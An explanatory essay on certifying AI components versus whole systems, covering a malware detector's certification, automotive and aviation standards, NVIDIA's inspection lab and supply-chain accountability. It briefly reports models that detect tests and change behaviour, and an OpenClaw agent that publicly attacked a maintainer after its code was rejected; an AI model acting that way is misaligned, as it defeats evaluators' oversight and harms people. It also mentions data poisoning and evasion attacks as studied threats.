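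Certificates of this kind suit properties that an assessor can define exactly. Ardagna and Bena, in *Non-Functional Certification of Modern Distributed Systems*, give the example of a service that counts as reliable if at least two copies of it run, spread across at least two zones. To test this, the assessor finds the software that manages the copies, then counts the copies and the zones. Any customer who needs that degree of reliability can use the result, because another assessor who ran the same test on the same set-up would get the same answer.

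Machine learning models are harder to certify. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, explain that older schemes describe a target as a list of parts with unambiguous behaviour, which does not fit a trained model. There is also no agreed definition of a property such as robustness. They conclude that the definition must include the method of verification. For example, a certificate for robustness against attack has to specify how the assessor made the attacks. Otherwise, two suppliers could both advertise robust models even if one model was tested against much weaker attacks.

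### Three results for one malware detector

Anisetti and colleagues describe a certification model as a triple, ⟨*p*, *ToC*, *E*⟩. Here *p* is the property to be certified, such as robustness or privacy, *ToC* is the target of certification, and *E* is the evidence collection model, which specifies how to gather evidence, for example through a series of tests. A certification authority writes the triple, and an accredited laboratory carries out *E* on its behalf. If the evidence supports *p*, the target can receive a certificate.

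For machine learning, Anisetti and colleagues use three such triples, one each for the training data, the training process and the trained model. Each triple has its own version of the property, its own target and its own way of collecting evidence. The training data are the most novel target. Older schemes examined software and sometimes how developers produced it, but a model also learns from its data. Anisetti and colleagues compare examining the data to evaluating a programmer's experience and skills.

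They try this on a malware detector that analyses performance data from the computer it protects, using a deep learning model trained on real and synthetic data. The property is robustness against inference-time attacks, in which someone disguises malware so that the trained model classifies it as harmless.

A detection technique checked the training data for poisoned samples, which are examples an attacker plants to teach the model wrong distinctions. It flagged none, so the data passed.

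For the training process, the property is the use of two strengthening techniques. Adversarial training trains the model on disguised examples, and randomised smoothing adds random noise so that small changes to an input matter less. Assessors examine the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developers had used neither technique, so the process failed.

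The assessor tests the trained model by sending it disguised malware and measuring recall, the share of the malware that it detects. The scheme requires recall above 0.95. The detector classified every disguised sample as harmless, so its recall was 0.

A single test of the finished model would have been enough to refuse the certificate. With all three results, an integrator can see no sign that cleaner data would help, and can ask the supplier to retrain the model with the two missing techniques. Anisetti and colleagues write that the failure of the process explains the failure of the model. This is plausible, but they did not retrain the detector and test it again, so the integrator should also ask for the retrained model's recall.

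Reporting the results separately also creates a risk. The scheme allows either a certificate for each part that passes or one certificate that merges all three results under fixed rules. With separate certificates, the supplier of this detector could obtain one for its training data that lists robustness against inference-time attacks as the certified property. That certificate would be accurate about the data, even though the detector missed all the disguised malware. Integrators therefore also need to see the results for the parts that failed.

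Some attacks use a model's predictions to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. According to Anisetti and colleagues, one such attack fails if the application shows users only the predicted label, even if the model has no special protection. How well the same model protects privacy can therefore depend on what the integrator chooses to display. Anisetti and colleagues accept this and say that certification should cover the application's behaviour, which the data, process and model produce. Their scheme provides a method for certifying components, but does not guarantee that a model's certificate will hold in every product.

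### What the Milan group left open

Anisetti and colleagues leave to future work the problem of combining certificates when an application contains several models and other components, each with parts of its own. Their malware detector, for example, needs both a robust model and performance data that hasn't been tampered with in transit, and certifying the model covers only the first of these. Ardagna and Bena also list how certified components contribute to the certification of the whole as an open research challenge. Researchers have proofs about how some properties combine and counterexamples for others.

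In *Certified Machine-Learning Models* (2020), Damiani and Ardagna proposed monitoring each model's behaviour in operation and combining the results into "dynamic, virtual certificates" for the whole application. They intended this to work even if the certifier knew nothing about how the models were trained. The same group's *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023) describes a system that ranks several available models on a property such as fairness while the application runs, and replaces the current model if another does better. It can also replace a model early if the property deteriorates badly.

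More recently, the group has worked to make assessments uniform. Bena (2025), in *New Paper Accepted*, describes a catalogue of the checks an assessor should carry out for a given property at each phase of an AI system's life. He calls it an initial version of a certification scheme.

### Parts certified for an assumed car

Car engineers can approve a part before anyone knows where it will be used. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. For example, the supplier of a microcontroller may not know whether a customer will use it in the brakes or the steering. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, including the level of safety the chip must support and any outside protection the chip needs, such as a separate circuit that takes over if it stops responding. The supplier then develops the chip to meet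 those assumptions and can have an independent body certify the result.

The car maker has to check every assumption about the car against its actual design. If the assumptions include a separate circuit that the car lacks, the engineers must add one, change the chip or show that the difference does not matter. They don't have to examine the chip's internal design again, but they still have to check that the chip fits the car's design.

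A certificate for the hiring firm's safety filter could likewise add to its conditions of use any assumptions about the surrounding product, such as that a human reviews every rejected applicant. A firm that rejects applicants automatically would then know what to test before relying on the filter.

This works only if the list of assumptions is complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, recommends using an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain how engineers arrived at the list and why nothing is missing. A reviewer can then check whether the supplier considered how customers would build the part in and whether the manufacturer considered the conditions of use. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently address functions that need a high awareness of their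 surroundings, which a separate standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers. This matters for AI because an engineer can state a chip's voltage range in one line but would struggle to list every kind of street a vision model may encounter.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

The chip company NVIDIA has applied a similar idea to robots and self-driving vehicles. It sells safety hardware and software called Halos and runs a laboratory that inspects other companies' products for use with Halos. The lab began with software and systems for cars on one of NVIDIA's platforms. The American accreditation body ANAB (2025) then extended the lab's accreditation to industrial, robotic and agricultural machines.

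NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the procedure. After a first meeting, the customer receives detailed checklists. The lab's inspectors then carry out a series of audits, record the open points after each one and write a report. They compare designs and documents with standards and with NVIDIA's own safety manuals and integration requirements. A camera supplier can use the resulting certificate to show many car makers that its camera meets the requirements for use with NVIDIA's system. For car makers, the lab checks that they have integrated the Halos parts correctly, which is the customer's part of the work under the out-of-context method.

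The certificate covers only the product that the lab inspected and the requirements it checked. An outside agency certifies the final vehicle or robot separately. The inspectors review designs and documents, so a Halos certificate does not replace measurements of how often a vision model fails to detect a pedestrian. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents the accreditation as independent verification that the lab is competent, consistent and impartial. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products that work with its platform, so a car maker choosing between NVIDIA and a rival would want evidence from someone who sells neither.

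### Forgery, cost, standards and trust

CSIRO's certification guide lists improved trust, faster adoption and an incentive to follow ethical principles as benefits of certification. It also lists four drawbacks: forged certificates, a complex and costly process, inconsistency between programmes, and certification authorities that people do not trust.

Forgery is probably the easiest problem to deal with, and CSIRO itself suggests issuing certificates as claims that others can verify. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate with a cryptographic link to the evidence behind it, so that anyone can detect a later change to either. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), the signed certificate also identifies the model, its version and the test data. The paper's example gives a compliance score of 0.808 for two linked components, with a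 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and requires recalibration after ninety days. An integrator's software could accept this score automatically if the firm's minimum were 0.75. If the minimum were 0.80, which falls inside the interval, the software would refer the decision to a person. A signature shows who issued the figures and that nobody has altered them since, but it cannot show that the tests were any good.

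Many customers can share the cost of certifying a popular model, which is the usual reply to objections about cost, but a component with five customers has too few to share it. Ardagna and Bena hope to reduce the cost by automating more of the assessment and making it part of development. Certification now tends to come after deployment, when changes are expensive.

Inconsistency between programmes is harder to remove. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) reports that an international working group on AI certification wants governments to set the objectives and provide resources. The group also calls for standardised impact assessments and for joint certificates that cover both a company's management system and its product. Certifying components would require further changes, because most existing schemes were not designed for them. *Practical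 Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that certification typically applies to entire systems, and that the Fraunhofer catalogue requires an AI component to be part of a larger system.

When certifiers are not trusted, supporters of certification point to accreditation, but this runs into the regress O'Neill described. Research on certification methods does not help much either. Ardagna and Bena observe that existing schemes usually assume that the authority, the laboratory and the supplier all behave honestly, and they make the same assumption in their own proposals.

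### Would certificates protect the incumbents?

If the law required certificates, large companies could afford them more easily than small ones. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites several comments making this point. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Another commenter feared that licensing would delay even error fixes for products already in use. OpenAI, however, supported licences for the most capable future models. Its position is consistent with a concern for safety, but also with the suspicion that established developers have less to fear from licensing.

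Certification costs more per customer when a supplier has few customers, which supports the objection. A $500,000 assessment adds $2,500 per customer for a supplier with 200 customers, but $100,000 for a supplier with five. Component certification therefore makes it easier for small firms to build products but harder for them to sell components.

Supporters reply that certification can be voluntary. Companies may, for example, use a tool that has not gone through the FDA's scheme. The agency's reviewers then consider the tool as part of the particular drug programme, according to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Process*. A small supplier could likewise sell an uncertified filter to an integrator willing to test it. NTIA considers it impractical to require certificates for all AI systems, and thinks a rigorous, independent voluntary scheme could encourage companies to compete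 on trustworthiness.

A certification scheme can be voluntary in law and still be hard to avoid. The working group convened by the Schwartz Reisman Institute wants governments to prefer certified systems when they buy AI, since suppliers will not pay for certificates that no customer asks for. As more buyers follow that advice, small suppliers have less choice about whether to get certified. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) suggests that a company could also put this pressure on suppliers without government help. If the large robot makers come to expect a Halos certificate, a sensor company without one may have few customers.

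## The case for certifying whole systems in use

Suppose the hiring firm obtains a certificate for every part it buys. The document reader rarely misreads a CV, the language model ranks women's and men's CVs alike in tests, and the filter stops insults. An employer then sets the tool to pass on only the top 5% of applicants and tells its recruiters to ignore the rest. Whether good applicants get interviews now depends on the cut-off, the recruiters and who applies, none of which the suppliers' assessors examined. Supporters of system certification conclude that an independent body should assess the finished system where a deployer uses it, because that is the only place anyone can find out whether it deserves trust.

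### Outputs and outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluation of AI measures outputs when it should measure outcomes. Outputs are properties that appear in controlled settings, such as benchmark scores, refusal rates and fairness test results. Outcomes are the effects of a system on people and institutions over time. If a language model screens job applicants, its ranking of a set of test CVs is an output, and who gets a job is an outcome. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes certification, so it has an interest in the paper's case for a new kind of certificate.

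A test of the model alone leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose and under whose supervision. It also covers only one point in time, and users later apply the system in ways nobody anticipated. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the most capable models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so testing may underestimate the risk from the models that most need scrutiny. Records of real use are better evidence of that risk because they do not depend on a test that the model might recognise.

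They also apply Akerlof's argument about lemons to whole systems. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The survey suggests that investors would welcome a reliable signal, but it is not evidence that the signal has to cover whole systems rather than components.

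### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten existing instruments as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. The instruments include UNESCO's guidance, the EU AI Act, Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark and a company's internal toolkit. None scored "strong" for impact. Eight scored "partial", while ISO/IEC 42001 and HELM Safety scored "none". The results were worse for market signalling, or whether buyers can recognise a result and act on it. Six instruments scored "none", and only the Digital Trust Label, a consumer label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, scored "strong".

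The scores are judgements made from published documents by people who were arguing for something new, and the table has seven dimensions, not the eight announced in the text. Their main finding, that none of the ten instruments requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is supposed to serve, is easier to check. A hiring tool could therefore satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the US NIST risk management framework and still choose candidates no better than chance.

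Whether this is a defect is debatable. A kettle's safety certificate does not show that the kettle is useful, and buyers can usually judge that for themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a technology with documented risks is worth deploying only if the benefit is clear, and they ask for proof of benefit in high-stakes settings. Their argument is convincing for hiring or medicine, where the people who bear the risk often did not choose the product, but it is much weaker for a spelling checker.

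### Five requirements and a ladder of tiers

The proposed scheme has five design requirements. It should produce standardised results, so that buyers can rank systems. It should assess deployed systems throughout their life and measure benefits as well as risks. An institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry should carry out the assessment. Finally, the scheme should turn the findings into a signal that markets can use.

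Assessing tools in the context where they are used makes them harder to rank. Suppose one hiring tool reduces the number of good applicants a hospital overlooks by 10%, and another reduces it by 4% at a supermarket. The first tool may be better, or the hospital may have had worse recruiters to begin with. An assessment becomes less useful to other deployers choosing between tools the more closely it fits one deployer's circumstances.

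Certificates would come in tiers, an idea borrowed from the green-building rating LEED, which has four levels and does not require a building to excel at everything. The base tier would rely on evidence that many responsible organisations already collect. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of good outcomes, much as medicine ranks a randomised trial above an expert's opinion. A system with excellent safety and transparency but no long-term evidence could get a base-tier certificate. That certificate would rest largely on the kind of evidence the paper criticises, and a buyer who noticed the mark but not the tier might assume that somebody had checked the outcomes.

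Tiers also partly answer the objection that organisations cannot yet measure all this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already have pre-release evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which an independent body could standardise and verify. This is plausible for the base tier, but much of that evidence concerns models, and a laboratory does not know whom an employer hired. To show that the tool raised the share of new staff who stay for a year from 80% to 85%, an employer would need roughly 900 hires with the tool and 900 without it, under the usual statistical conventions. Few employers hire that many people for comparable jobs, so most evidence about outcomes would have to come from many employers together. A new product would have no such evidence when its first customers were deciding whether to buy it.

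Another objection is that elected legislatures, not voluntary schemes, should set the rules. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more authority, but think it moves too slowly to shape a fast-changing market. They want law to set the minimum, standards to translate that minimum into technical specifications, and certifiers to check systems against the standards. They cite a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against the state's objectives. The law shows that some politicians support the idea, but the pilot is too new to show whether it works.

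They concede that certificates will change little if buyers choose on price and convenience, so they want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take certification into account. They cite SOC 2 as a precedent. It became nearly compulsory because large customers demanded it, even though it does not measure outcomes.

### A runway detector and the aircraft around it

Safety engineers start with the whole system because a component's requirements depend on its role in that system. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that aviation engineers begin by listing what the aircraft must do and how serious the loss of each function would be. The severity then helps determine the system's architecture and the development assurance level, which runs from E to A, with A the most demanding. The same camera could therefore face strict requirements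 in one aircraft design and mild ones in another.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, apply this method to an autonomous cargo aircraft under development at Xwing, where two of them worked. A neural network finds the runway in camera images but does not fly the aircraft. Conventional software discards detections with low confidence, checks that the runway's corners make geometric sense, and compares the resulting position with estimates from satellite navigation and the airport's landing signals. Because the network's role is limited, a missed runway counts as a "major" failure, which puts the network at level C, with a permitted failure probability of one in 10,000 approaches. But erroneous pitch information could be catastrophic, so its limit is one in a billion.

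To check the network against its limit, the engineers describe the conditions in which it will operate and how often each occurs. The failure probability is then

*P*(fail) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of condition *x* and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the network fails in that condition and 0 if it does not. (For continuous conditions such as distance, the sum becomes an integral.) Only *f* describes the network, while *p* describes the airline's operations. Suppose a detector never fails in clear weather but fails in one out of every hundred foggy approaches. If 1% of an airline's approaches are foggy, the failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and the detector just meets the limit. If 20% are foggy, it is 2 × 10⁻³, twenty times too high, although the detector is exactly the same.

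Testing every condition would take too long, so an algorithm picks the simulated approaches that reveal most about where the network begins to fail. In the published example, Durand and colleagues varied only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and deliberately stopped the search after 33 rounds. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. Improving the network was one option, but they also suggest switching it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which would bring the estimate within the limit without changing the network. They conclude that safety emerges from the system as a whole and is not a property of individual components.

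The estimate can be no more accurate than the simulator. The real images set aside for the final test came from nine flights, whereas demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence through flight tests alone would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Durand and colleagues recommend flight tests at the points the algorithm selects, to check the simulator where its accuracy matters most. They also trained the network on every runway where Xwing's airline expected to use it, so a good result would be little evidence of how it would perform at other airports.

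### What aviation regulators have adopted since

The Xwing team was using its method to support an application to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, which decides on learned components case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an early agreement for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA and Collins chose this network partly because a mistake would do little harm. It is at level D, one step below the runway detector.

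The European regulator, EASA, started with general guidance. It initially accepts learned components only at level C or below, and only if their training ended before they entered service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a component does not qualify for a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. If the developer changes the computer the network runs on, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over, and an analysis has to establish which evidence still holds.

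EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The industry's joint standard for machine learning in aircraft has also been delayed. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for the standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. By that June, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) gave the target as December.

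The aviation example therefore supports the claim that requirements should come from the system. It does not support skipping the components, because both regulators still want detailed evidence about the network itself. The aviation industry also has decades of experience with safety analysis and regulators who can ground an aircraft. If it needs years to agree on how to certify a network that finds runways, hiring tools are unlikely to get equally rigorous certification soon.

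### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried out an assurance procedure for ordinary organisations. They define assurance as an outside examination of both how people built a system and what resulted, with advice on improvement. The procedure produces a graded report, not a certificate, but a certifier could use the same steps.

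The assessor begins with a responsibility matrix, which sets out how much leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should be involved at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring in service. The assessor then interviews each group using questions from a protocol, collects data, code and documents, and rates the system on a maturity matrix with four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Most topics get two ratings, one for the process and one for the result. For example, the process rating for fit with the organisation's work depends on whether the team studied how staff do the task today, and the result rating depends on whether the AI system is any better. The assessor uses a report template to turn the ratings into an overall grade and recommendations. The possible grades include one for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to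 judge.

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people for the first system and seven for the second. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

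The interviews uncovered faults that no test of a model would have found, so an assessor could have certified either model as accurate without learning of them. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show they were doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who was supposed to use its tool wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out.

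This is a weak test of the procedure, though. The researchers designed the maturity matrix partly from the interviews about the tagging tool, so only the housing tool was a new case. They did not collect the data, performance figures or documents that the procedure requires, so the half of it concerned with results went largely untested. They interviewed nobody who needed housing. The experts mostly expected the method to work, but nobody has followed a system over time to see whether it improved. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped fund the research.

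Three of the experts also thought the procedure needed changes for organisations that use third-party models, such as a separate role for integrators. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting outside assurance, since internal teams know the business better.

### An assessment for every deployment

Cost is the most serious objection to certifying systems in use. If 200 firms build hiring tools on the same language model and each sells to 50 employers, there are 10,000 deployments. Assessing them all at a hypothetical $20,000 each would cost $200 million, compared with $500,000 for the single thorough assessment of the model in the previous section's example. Employers would also have to pay again after significant changes. Small employers might give up on AI tools or buy cheap assessments that are mostly paperwork.

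Supporters can reply that a system assessor can reuse the results of component certification. The assessor of the hiring tool could take the document reader's measured error rate from its certificate, confirm that the employer runs the same version on the same kind of CV, and concentrate on the cut-off score, the recruiters and the applicants who were turned away. If this cut the price of each assessment to $5,000, the total would fall to $50 million. That is still a hundred times the cost of assessing the model once, so it makes sense to reserve full assessments for systems that can seriously harm people.

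EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does need qualification if people rely on the output without checking it. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters read every CV would need less evidence about its ranking model than an employer that uses the model to reject applicants automatically.

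To be reused in this way, a component certificate has to include more than a pass result. Durand and colleagues could compare their runway detector with the aircraft's requirements because they had a failure probability and knew which conditions it covered. If a certificate had only called the detector "robust", they would have had to measure it again. The system assessor also has to determine whether the components keep their certified properties when combined, which no supplier can do alone.

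## The case for keeping responsibility with those who build and deploy

Suppose an applicant with a foreign degree complains that the hiring tool rejected her unfairly. The employer refers her to the integrator, and the integrator produces three certificates, one for each part it bought. All three are accurate, but none covers foreign degrees. Nobody at either company checked how the tool treats such applicants, because both assumed the assessors had. Some critics of certification expect cases like this to be common. They argue that even an accurate certificate gives developers a respectable reason to stop asking questions. They want integrators and deployers to remain responsible for the whole product, whatever certificates their suppliers have. Most of their evidence comes from research on how engineers think about harm, not on certification.

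### Engineers and the next person in the chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who develop AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. Participants included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, university researchers, and contributors to six open-source projects. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, so the interviews show how some engineers reason but not how common that reasoning is.

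Interview participants pictured their industry as a chain, with general-purpose research at the top and finished products at the bottom. They believed that developers gain control over harm as the range of possible uses narrows. An academic near the top had developed a method for optimising models that he thought people could apply almost anywhere. Asked about misuse, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. Work at this end of the chain was also compared to a pipe-making machine that a customer uses to make gun barrels.

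In the middle of the supply chain, an engineer built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was an open-source project. He also did not think it was his job to fix bias in the translations, since he believed any engineer who used his work would know about the problem. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further down the chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients knew much more about who his customers were. Yet he was relieved that programme managers dealt with them, and his company was changing its procedures to keep him out of those conversations.

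Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that developers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as someone else's job, including the software's effects on people. Commercial pressure has a similar effect. One participant said his company was too focused on growth to be much concerned with ethical AI.

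Company ethics reviews did not solve the problem. Engineers often faced questions on the review forms about things they did not know or had no authority to decide. Some teams gave the work to contractors. One contractor wrote a team's first model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses, performance and limits.

There were exceptions. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. In another case, an engineer watched a client's footage of garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system her team was supposed to build would report their breaks as idleness. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She had seen the client's data, which the supplier of a general-purpose component may never see.

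### Where a certificate would fit

Widder and Nafus describe three ways forward. They did not study certification, so the place of a component certificate in each is an inference.

Companies could work within modularity. Each developer would answer a defined set of questions, staff in sales, law and user research would answer others, and a model card would accompany the model so that each company could add what it learned. This would be easy to introduce because it keeps the existing division of labour. But it gives the people affected no part in the process, and it relies on policymakers to deal with any serious harm that does not fit into a module.

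Companies could also require their suppliers by contract to provide information, and ask them harder questions, such as whether the people in the training data consented and how much the data labellers earned. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions. These measures would make harmful uses harder but would not prevent them, nor would they ensure that anyone hears from the people harmed.

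The most radical option is to reject modularity and build software together with the people it will affect. Developers in one American project met community health workers weekly for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six months, to create a patient intake form. Widder and Nafus expect this approach to cause less harm, but it is slow, and it does not settle which existing tools such a team should accept.

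A component certificate fits the modular approach best, since its main attraction is that buyers do not have to look inside the component. Widder and Nafus suspect that model cards similarly appeal to developers because, once someone has made the declaration, "the matter is settled". Participants in their study were often unsure who had the authority to make claims about a model. An independent assessor would remove that doubt, so a certificate could settle the matter more firmly. A certificate could also strengthen an interface if customers could question the assessor and add their own findings. A team that builds everything with its users would have less need for a certificate.

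### The accountability horizon

Even conscientious engineers can see only part of the supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the accountability horizon. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but not much beyond that. The hiring firm knows who supplies its document reader, but it may not know that this supplier rents a model from a cloud company, or who labelled the data for that model. Research does not yet provide this information. In their 2026 map of the industry, Cen and colleagues describe the documentation of such relationships as relatively underdeveloped.

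A technology's risks are hard to assess because an assessor has to know both how the supplier developed it and how the customer will use it. Suppliers know about the development and customers about the use, but in many cases nobody knows enough about both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that suppliers withhold knowledge of risks mostly to protect commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise when several companies' technologies interact, and appear only in use.

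Companies can add standing instructions, called system prompts, to a language model's input. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompts and see only those, although the combination shapes what the model does. If a company building a hiring tool instructs the model to prefer candidates without career breaks, a certificate based on tests of the model alone is weak evidence of how the tool treats parents.

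This supports the critics' doubts about component certificates, but it also makes their own proposal harder to carry out. An integrator cannot answer for the training of a model it cannot examine. Cobbe and colleagues raised this objection to the draft EU AI Act, which could have made a customer who used an AI service for a new purpose responsible for the training and testing of the underlying system. The customer could not have met these duties and might have been tempted to pretend that it had, while the developer, who could have met them, would have had no obligations.

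Integrators can take responsibility for the whole product only if suppliers give them enough information. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring companies to disclose their arrangements. They also suggest that suppliers check who their customers are, as banks do, though this would let suppliers see only a step or two further along the supply chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that companies need a way to report problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them. He also warns that small businesses may not have the power or access to deal with every risk in what they sell.

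### When a guarantee becomes an excuse

Cooper and colleagues describe a hypothetical tumour detector whose developers promise 94% accuracy and show that it achieves this in practice. When a patient gets a wrong result, the developers can reply that the model is working exactly as expected. The 6% error rate begins to look unavoidable, although it results from people's decisions. A certificate that recorded the 94% accuracy would give the developers the same excuse, with an independent body's endorsement.

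When the company Northpointe faced evidence of bias in its risk-assessment tool, it similarly argued that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one measure on which no bias was detectable. An integrator could use a certificate in the same way if the assessor happened to have chosen a favourable measure.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes another invented case, in which a failure involves several suppliers. One company's model transcribes doctors' dictation into patient records. Another company's model uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model begins to misjudge some patients' risk, doctors respond too slowly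 to high-risk cases, and several hospitals stop using the sepsis model. The transcription company may never find out that it caused the problem.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to such a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. Each response has to be achievable, and the companies have to agree to it or be forced to accept it. A hospital can stop the immediate harm by switching off the sepsis model, but buying a rival model may not help if it uses the same faulty transcripts. Compensation requires someone to trace the fault to the update while each supplier plausibly blames another. If one company owned the whole chain, it could find the fault more easily but would have little incentive to admit it. This is a thought experiment, not based on interviews or fieldwork, so it explains how responsibility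 can get lost but not how often it does.

Certificates could make such an investigation easier or harder. If the transcription model's certificate recorded the version tested, an investigator would quickly notice that the hospital was running a newer one. But if every supplier had a certificate, each could also use its own to argue that the fault must lie elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on certificates can be set out as follows:

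1. When a component has a certificate, the people who build with it treat the question of its safety as settled.
2. People do not reopen questions they consider settled.
3. Some harms depend on how and where someone uses a component, so the component's assessor cannot have examined them.
4. Therefore, these harms go unexamined.

Some harms clearly depend on context, such as where an employer sets the cut-off score, but others hardly do. A document reader that leaks CVs to strangers is dangerous in any product, and a component assessor is well placed to discover the leak. The argument from context is therefore a reason to examine the context as well as the components.

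The claim that a certificate settles the question is weaker, because it conflates two questions. A filter's certificate might settle whether the filter blocks insults in English. The conclusion follows only if integrators also think the certificate settles whether the hiring tool is fair, which is a much larger question. Some probably do, but Widder and Nafus's remark about model cards is a conjecture.

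In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed a different set of 27 interviews, with technical, legal and other AI specialists. One machine learning engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames its supplier, and imagined them saying, "I am just using someone else's component." This shows that the excuse comes readily to mind, but the engineer was drawing an analogy and did not mention certificates. Experiments and surveys on how people rely on certificates provide better evidence.

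Companies sometimes reopen settled questions, but they often seem to do so only after an outsider has found harm, which is too late for an applicant who has already lost the job. Brown describes how a Brazilian police investigation in 2021 found that companies had been taking illegal gold from Indigenous land since 2015. Some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the electronics industry had supplier codes of conduct and audits. A participant in the study by Widder and Nafus said his company had cancelled a customer's contract over an unethical use that the press had reported widely. Buyers do sometimes reexamine suppliers they had accepted. Apple told reporters that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refiners from its supply chain since 2009.

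### Components with no evidence at all

Supporters of certification can fairly reply that integrators already accept components without independent evidence. The translation engineer passed responsibility to his client without a certificate to justify it. If engineers already regard harm as someone else's responsibility, certificates did not cause that attitude, and a certificate would at least mean that somebody had examined the component.

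Nguyen and colleagues describe what can happen without such evidence in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose supply chain includes framework developers, model providers, plug-in authors, platforms and the people who run it. The licence connecting them disclaims all liability. The project has no compliance requirements, and more than 26% of its community-written plug-ins contain vulnerabilities. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a well-known software library after the agent's proposed code was rejected. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running it. Certifying the plug-ins might have exposed some vulnerabilities, but would not have revealed who was running the agent.

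Whether certificates make matters worse depends on how much other checking they displace. Suppose 30 out of 100 integrators would test their finished hiring tools on realistic applicants if the language model had no certificate, but only 20 would if it had one. Ten more tools would then reach employers without that test, although the assessor might have found a fault that would otherwise have been in all 100. The critics' case is therefore strongest for a component that has few faults of its own but many sensitive uses, such as a good general-purpose language model. Certifying it would uncover little and could give false reassurance about every product built on it.

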